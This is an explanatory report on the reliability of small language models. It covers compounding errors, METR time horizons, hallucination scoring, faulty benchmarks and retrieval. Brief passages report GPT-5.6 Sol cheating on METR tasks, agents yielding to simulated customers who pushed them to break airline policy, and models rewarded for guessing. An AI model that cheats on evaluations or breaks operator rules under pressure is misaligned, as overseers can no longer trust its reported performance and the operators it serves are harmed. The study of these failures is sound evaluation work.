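The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, but in this experiment it fell as the runs went on. One possible reason is that models handle long texts less well. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes, which remain in the text it is reading, lead it to make more.

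To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

Both effects occurred. When the record contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less, and models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the record contained errors, accuracy fell further, and the fall grew with the share of errors. Increasing model size did not reduce this second effect, which also appeared in very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

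Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They think this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA and a simulated online shop. Chakrabarti measured long written answers and found a similar pattern, with false claims following one another.

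Small models are at a disadvantage even though large models also copy their own errors. They handle long texts less well and tend to make their first mistake sooner, so self-conditioning can affect more of the task.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen 3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer in the record was wrong.

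Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Second, the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without using their old answers. Removing old turns from the record also helped ordinary models, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling a model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

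Reasoning also let models do more steps at once. Another test measured the longest list of words a model could add up in a single turn and still be correct at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words.

| Reasoning model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,940 |
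| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column uses the formula for pⁿ, which assumes that errors are independent. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and none is small, so the table doesn't show how far a small reasoning model would get.

Reasoning is also less practical on a laptop, because it takes time and fills the model's working memory. An agent that reasons at every step of a long task may run out of that memory before self-conditioning becomes a problem.

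### Measuring tasks in human time

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so the testing organisation METR measures their length by how long a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, in which METR runs an agent about six times on each of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, and agents often finish much faster than people do.

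Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a version of pⁿ explains these results. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next minute of a task if it hasn't failed so far, where the minutes are those a human would need. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ acts as a half-life:

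- chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability q, called its horizon, is T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5, where T₅₀ is the half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

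If the hazard rate is constant, a long task may be a series of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, with little ability to recover from an earlier failure. Ord described the evidence for this as suggestive. His formula predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then tested, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

Newer results fit less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that copied the values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists these:

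| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If a model's hazard rate were constant, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The ratio is higher for all six models, so they fail more often on fairly short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest. The individual ratios are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours.

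### Evidence against a constant hazard

Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a more flexible model called the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate can rise or fall:

- chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for human experts was 0.37. Better models had lower hazard rates throughout the task, but κ had changed little over the years.

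The choice of curve makes an enormous difference when a user needs high reliability. These are the results for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, including the log-logistic curve that METR uses, with its slope set to 1:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
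| Log-logistic | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right at high success rates, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A failure rate that declines over a task also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks, because they contain no difficult steps, and has a 2% chance of failing at each step of the other half. It gets through the first 50 steps in 68% of runs, and through the next 50 in 83% of the remaining runs. Its chance of failing at each step stays the same within every task. The success rate rises because many runs on difficult tasks have already failed, so a larger share of the remaining runs are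 on easy ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. A mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. A plot of success against task length therefore cannot show that the hazard declines within a task, however many tasks it includes.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate is constant within each task. If it is, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rate falls during a task, success at the two-hour task should be more likely than two successes at the one-hour task, because the agent goes through the riskier early part only once.

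Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed towards a rising hazard. In the newer data, it did so for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when he used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

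The test assumes, among other things, that runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones. A rising hazard could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao says settling the question requires experiments with the same task at several lengths. In one such experiment, Sinha and colleagues' adding task, the error rate rose for models that didn't reason.

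The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

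### Consistency on long tasks

A 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent solves every task of that length half the time or solves half of the tasks every time. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR reports that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao notes that in METR's data, all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs of equally long tasks were independent. The agents are therefore more like the invoice model that always misreads handwriting than the one that makes random mistakes. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that requiring agents to succeed in four out of four attempts shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. The factor would be four if every task had the same constant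 hazard rate.

A company could therefore run an agent repeatedly on the same tasks to find the ones it always solves, though the company would still have to watch for new tasks that look similar but that the agent can't solve.

### The latest horizons and their limits

The length of tasks that AI models can finish has grown quickly. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months.

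Measurements at this length are imprecise. Cotra, who works for METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's earlier task set contained few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. METR also could not give GPT-5.6 Sol a dependable horizon because the model cheated on tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success.

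Agents also do worse on everyday work than on METR's self-contained tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. The extrapolation implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while the internal data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

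Some of that gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam addresses. Such tasks would lower the success rate at every length. OpenAI's agents do much better at the 50% level. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, far longer than 12 minutes. The two figures may cover different tasks and models, but they suggest that an agent can complete many long tasks and still fail a surprising number of short ones.

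METR focuses on the most capable models, so its results are limited evidence about small ones. The open models METR lists include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, all far too large to run on an ordinary laptop. Even if small models trail large ones by a fixed number of months at 50% success, the lag at 99% could be different.

### When agents repair their mistakes

All of these calculations change if an agent can notice an error and fix it. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, and the repairs have no side effects, the chance of completing a task becomes:

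- (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that is 99% accurate per step and repairs nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. Over 100 steps, these repairs raise its success rate from 37% to 90%. Recovery could therefore make up for a small model's higher error rate. A model that errs on 2% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors completes a 100-step task 82% of the time, compared with 78% for one that errs on 0.5% of steps and repairs half of its errors.

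The benefit depends on which mistakes the agent can detect. A wrongly formatted tool call produces an error message, and the laptop models Böckeler tried could usually correct such calls. A wrong but valid database entry produces no error message, so the agent continues as if the step had succeeded. Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, may also be impossible to undo. The share r is therefore likely to be high for some kinds of step and close to zero for others.

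In the business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues ran, the agents' most common fault by far was failing to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. This doesn't give the recovery rate, because it leaves out the runs in which an agent recovered and succeeded, but it does show that the first error often doesn't decide the outcome. Training a small model to respond properly to error messages might help it more than raising its accuracy on each step by a fraction of a percentage point.

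Recovering from mistakes helps less when some steps are much harder than others. If 99 steps of a task are certain to succeed and one has a 50% chance, the task succeeds 50% of the time. Applying the simple formula to the average accuracy of 99.5% gives 61% (0.995^100), which is too high. The agent can only do better by improving at the hard step, and retrying won't help if that step is beyond a small model's ability.

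## Why benchmark scores miss unreliability, and how testing has changed

Comparisons of small models usually give one accuracy figure for each benchmark. That figure doesn't show how a model's errors will build up over a long task, and it can mislead even about single questions. Most benchmarks reward guessing, some mark correct answers as wrong, and testers often ask each question only once, in wording that developers have already seen. Researchers have proposed remedies for all these faults, and the main rankings have begun to adopt some.

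### Grading that rewards guessing

OpenAI published results for two of its cheaper models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. The newer model is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so the comparison shows how readily a cheap model declines to answer but can't isolate the effect of small size.

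Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is then never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible responses. At least one of the finitely many plausible responses must be correct, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being correct, and giving that response earns more on average than declining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

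The proof concerns the best strategy for a test, and a model will use that strategy only if its developer trains or selects it for high scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this throughout their work, when they choose training data, designs and methods. The proof doesn't establish this claim about developers' behavior.

A mid-2025 review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave essentially no credit for declining to answer. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which Epoch AI used to estimate how far small models lag behind the best. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades chat replies from 1 to 10. Its guidelines suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

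One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

Several benchmarks already test for hallucination, but OpenAI argues that they have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding an open rubric to the main benchmarks, an instruction that tells the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions.

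Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0. A model with a chance q of being right can expect q − L(1 − q) points from answering. This is above zero only if q is greater than a threshold t:

- t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

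Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two OpenAI models, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions with no instruction about scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
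| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined more questions, not because it had less knowledge. When it was allowed to decline, about 43% of its answers were right. When it was told to guess, only about 9% of the additional answers were right. A cheap model can therefore be usefully selective about which questions it answers, but ordinary accuracy penalizes it for declining the rest.

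In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. Each cell shows the score without the safeguard and then with it, as a percentage of the maximum:

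| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

A developer who added the safeguard would see accuracy fall by 3 to 13 points under ordinary grading. When the grading rule was stated, the safeguard raised every score, partly because if errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 even without any safeguard.

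The models were still badly overconfident when errors carried a large penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough.

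Someone also has to choose the penalty, and no single penalty suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Testers can use several penalties, but anyone who wants a single ranking must decide how much each one counts. Users rarely state a penalty, so a model could follow the rule in a test and keep guessing in ordinary use. The scoring also has no category for answers hedged with phrases such as "I would guess".

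The main experiment didn't include any small models. GPT-5-mini guessed more when told to, but this doesn't show that it, or a model running on a laptop, would become suitably cautious if told that errors have serious consequences.

### Errors in the answer key

Faulty questions in a benchmark can also hide unreliability. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) that researchers usually abandon a benchmark once the best models score 90% to 95%, because they assume that flaws in the benchmark cause the remaining errors. Developers then have little reason to work on the last few per cent, although a company may care a great deal whether a model fails one time in twenty or almost never.

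To see how many of those errors were real, the researchers cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks covering school mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They had several leading models answer every question, then inspected each question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 66 of 250 from HotpotQA, a reading test. One of the removed GSM8K questions mentions ten market stalls and then refers to twenty. This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the key.

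On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. But almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, except the simplest mathematics sets. For example, one question included a sentence saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most models answered that "it" referred to the pen rather than the coffee.

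Cheaper models made more of these mistakes than larger models from the same developer. The percentages below are averages over the five text categories:

| Cheaper model | Errors | Larger model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.9% | GPT-4o (August version) | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.2% |
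| Mistral Small | 11.1% | Mistral Large | 3.5% |

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The gap also varied with the task. On the cleaned GSM8K questions, GPT-4o mini made 6 errors in 274, while two versions of GPT-4o made 4 and 7. On questions about tables, GPT-4o mini made 14 errors in 173, while the same two versions made 2 and 1. A small model can therefore be about as dependable as a large one on a narrow job, as Belcak and colleagues argue, but an average over many tasks won't show which jobs those are.

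Clean questions also make patterns of error easier to notice. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small each gave the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up even when a division had no remainder. For example, it calculated that 4,422 students need 737 six-seat buses, then answered 738. A company that knows about such a pattern can work around it, as with the invoice model that misreads handwriting.

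### Faulty tests for agents

Agent benchmarks have similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors that Cuadron and colleagues had found. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks separately in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and judged 25 faulty. Nine had expected actions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

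Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents' average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was therefore only about 1.6%, so those tasks had been almost impossible to pass reliably.

Agents fail an impossible task every time, so it makes them look less capable but not less consistent. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of the full and cleaned task sets, in which accuracy rose considerably on the cleaned set but consistency did not reliably improve. Calibration improved the most, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers wrong. Some of the overconfidence measured on the full set therefore came from errors in the benchmark.

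A grader can also be too lenient. τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, includes 24 airline tasks whose reference solution makes no change to the database, according to *Veritas* (2026). On these tasks, an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that responds correctly. This could inflate the scores of weak models in particular. In Simon Couch's coding test, Mistral 3.1 described the right steps without making any tool calls, and an agent that did the same could pass one of these airline tasks.

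Kirgis and colleagues recommend that testers read an agent's logs instead of relying on its final score. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, since both are signs of a faulty answer key. They then had language models assess the logs and checked the results by hand.

Agents with similar scores also behaved differently in the logs. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two had about the same pass^5.

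Language models can make mistakes when they read logs too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the judgements.

Testers have begun to correct their graders. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of τ³-Banking, a customer service benchmark from the same family. The earlier version's grader had misjudged some runs in which the agent ran into trouble and recovered. Scores in Artificial Analysis's overall index rose slightly after that month's updates, and the rankings hardly changed. Such errors matter for small models because recovery is one of the main ways they could make up for a higher error rate on individual steps.

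### Whether small models cope worse with rewording

A model may answer a benchmark question correctly but fail when a user words it differently. To measure this, researchers add typos, substitute synonyms or change the format, and compare accuracy before and after. Rabanser and colleagues argue that benchmarks should routinely generate new variants of each task, run each variant several times and repeat the tests as an agent's tools and data change.

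Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether small models lose more accuracy than large ones when questions are altered. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French questions. Within the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models lost less accuracy, but even the stronger alterations reduced each model's accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points on average. The larger models' confidence was no more stable. Qwen 3 32B lost less accuracy than Qwen 3 14B, but the probability it gave to correct answers fell more.

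Models with 1 or 2 billion parameters sometimes lose far more accuracy than larger models when the prompt changes. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the prompt reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B by 36% and that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B by 25%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 10% and 13%. But Llama 3.2 1B also lost only 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, lost 22%. *LANTERN* (2026) also found uneven results among small models. Gemma 2 2B lost nearly 10% when the answer choices changed, while typos slightly improved the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on one type of question. Among much larger models, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that leading commercial models lost about as many points as open ones.

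Whether larger or smaller models lose more from reworded questions can depend on the benchmark. When *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, larger models tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On the reading test SQuAD and the medical test AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67). Larger models may have lost more on MMLU because they had memorised more of its published questions, or because small models score lower to begin with and so have fewer points to lose.

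Models can also rank differently depending on whether researchers report the loss in percentage points or as a share of original accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on increasingly altered questions. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an open model small enough for a laptop, fell from 72% on the original questions to 41% at the most severe level, while o4-mini fell from 98% to 65%. Phi-4-mini lost fewer percentage points (31 against 33) but a larger share of its original accuracy (43% against 34%). Much of this loss came from questions with impossible premises, which appear only at the most severe level. Milder changes caused much smaller losses for all four models.

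A model can give the same answer when a question is reworded and still be wrong, as some weaker models did in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). Among the larger models in the study, those that were more consistent across rewordings were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

Size makes a much clearer difference when the prompt contains a mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), models had to continue a partly worked mathematics problem that contained a planted error. Accuracy fell by 56 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, 58 for Ministral 3B and 35 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7 for GPT-5.2 and 3 for a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The small models tended to accept the faulty step and build on it.

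Sinha and colleagues found that larger models still repeated their own errors in a long record of answers. Spotting one wrong step in a worked solution may be a different skill. On the evidence so far, a company has more reason to worry about giving a small model faulty material than about how its users phrase their requests.

### Tuning to the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark. Epoch AI found that open models trail further on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that some developers do this, although the finding covers open models of every size.

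*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) explains how the market for training environments can distort a composite score, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Developers buy simulated work environments to train their agents. The leading American laboratories pay the most for new ones, and their competitors buy them later at a steep discount. If an environment resembles a test in a popular index, a competitor can keep up on that test without necessarily keeping up on other work. Lambert notes that open models are far behind on a few unusual benchmarks, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and that their users have to start afresh more often in long sessions.

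He doesn't think tuning explains most of the progress in open models. They also do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks that their developers are unlikely to have targeted, and he considers them genuinely strong. He doesn't think the problem is confined to open models either. Google's Gemini 3 had excellent scores but, in his view, hardly mattered where people were using agents.

Lambert compares open models with closed ones, not small with large. His argument probably also applies to small open models, since some of the same companies make them and face the same pressure to publish impressive scores. A stronger test would compare small and large models on newly written questions of equal difficulty, which none of the rewording studies did.

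Keeping some benchmark questions private makes tuning easier to detect. When Artificial Analysis released the current version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and on average models did no better on the public questions. Developers had apparently not gained much from tuning to this benchmark by then.

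### What the headline rankings count

The index that Lambert discusses, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now combines nine evaluations in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists accuracy on AA-Omniscience as 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination on the same test as 5%. In June 2026, these weights were 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

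Within AA-Omniscience, these weights are enough to discourage guessing. One more right answer raises accuracy, while one more wrong answer raises the hallucination rate. If c is a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, an extra answer with a chance q of being right improves the index only if:

- q > 1 / (3 − 2c − H)

A model with 20% accuracy and an 80% hallucination rate therefore gains only from answers that are more than 56% likely to be right. This is close to the 50% threshold implied by the net score.

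Avoiding hallucination has little weight in the index as a whole, though. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 90% to 10% would gain 4 points on the index, about as much as it could gain by improving its score by 27 points on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark with a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis' *能力指数の方法論*, the Japanese version of its methodology page, gives avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% even in an index meant for finance, where a made-up figure could be expensive.

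Other parts of the index also reward dependable work. AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, counts the objectives an agent completes without breaking its safety rules. FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's change, which is a stricter standard than passing the project's tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. But the index has no separate component for consistency across repeated runs.

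Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark outside the index, has the strictest penalty for hallucination. It consists of 120 private legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each document against a list of criteria and check its statements against the source material. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This scoring strongly favors leaving out doubtful claims, but it doesn't reward declining a whole task, because submitting nothing also earns no credit.

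Rabanser and colleagues publish their results on a dashboard where anyone can compare models on each measure. It shows what a fuller report on a model could look like, but their study covers only hosted models, so the dashboard doesn't directly help someone choosing a model to run on a laptop.

Laboratories report some of these measures themselves. OpenAI published the error and abstention rates for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a cheap hosted model, in the GPT-5 system card, the document that accompanied GPT-5's release. Anthropic used the net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a large model.

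Such figures are harder to find for small models that anyone can download. The net scores for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B came from Artificial Analysis, not from Alibaba or Google. When Bojie Li collected the scores that developers had reported, he used SimpleQA results for only a third as many models as he did GPQA-Diamond results. A company considering a small open model may therefore have to run its own tests of how often the model hallucinates and how consistent it is.

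## Ways to build a dependable system from a small model

Developers can make up for some of a small model's errors with software that looks up facts, restricts what the model writes, compares several of its answers, or sends difficult requests elsewhere. Each method removes only some kinds of error, so developers need to know how their model fails before choosing a method.

### Looking up missing facts

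Retrieval supplies facts that a small model has no room to store. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best few to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. The method works only if the collection contains the fact, the search finds it and the model uses it correctly. If the first condition holds for 95% of questions, the second for 90% of those and the third for 85% of the ones that remain, the user gets a correct answer from the documents about 73% of the time.

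In some systems the model decides when to search and what to search for. Small models have more gaps in their knowledge than large ones, but they search less. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models of several sizes on questions that require facts from more than one page. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ran 1.72 searches per question, and the 32-billion-parameter model ran 3.02. The small models often made up an answer instead, or got the format of the search call wrong.

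Liu and colleagues first tried distillation on the large model's successful runs, which helped only a little. The large model sometimes answered from memory, and the small model copied that habit without having stored the same facts. The researchers then kept only the runs in which the large model had looked up everything it needed. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer, out of 100:

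| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, trained on all successful runs | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, trained to search every time | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 58.2 | 71.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 |

Training the small model to search every time brought it almost level with the 8-billion-parameter one on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, but not on BrowseComp-Plus, which is much harder. The training also helped with failed searches. With 10% of searches set to fail, scores fell by about 12 points for small models without the training and about 2 points for those with it.

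The evidence conflicts on how well small models use the passages they find. When Liu and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model the evidence that the large model had found, it answered 74.7% of the questions correctly. The large model had got all of these questions right, so they were probably easier than average. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports far worse results for older models. Even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer from memory, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version answered 10%.

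Pandey's figures probably make small models look worse than they are. The scoring required an exact match, and accepting partial or wordy answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's result to about 21%. The passages also came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet a passage containing the answer turned up for 76% of the questions. Many of these passages were probably unrelated to the question and contained the right name or number by coincidence.

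The study is better evidence that unhelpful text does harm. When Pandey added ordinary search results to the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B lost about half of the answers it had previously got right from memory. The overall effect of retrieval is therefore:

- change in accuracy = share of questions the model could not answer × gain on those − share it could answer × loss on those

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the net change was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a loss of 3 percentage points. With passages that contained the answer, the model instead gained about 4 points.

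By this formula, retrieval should help most when a model knows little about the subject, and two newer results fit this. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, a specialised branch of physics. Retrieval raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 34.7 to between 48 and 50, depending on the search system, while the much larger GPT-5.4 gained far less. Most of Gemma 4's gain came from making fewer serious errors.

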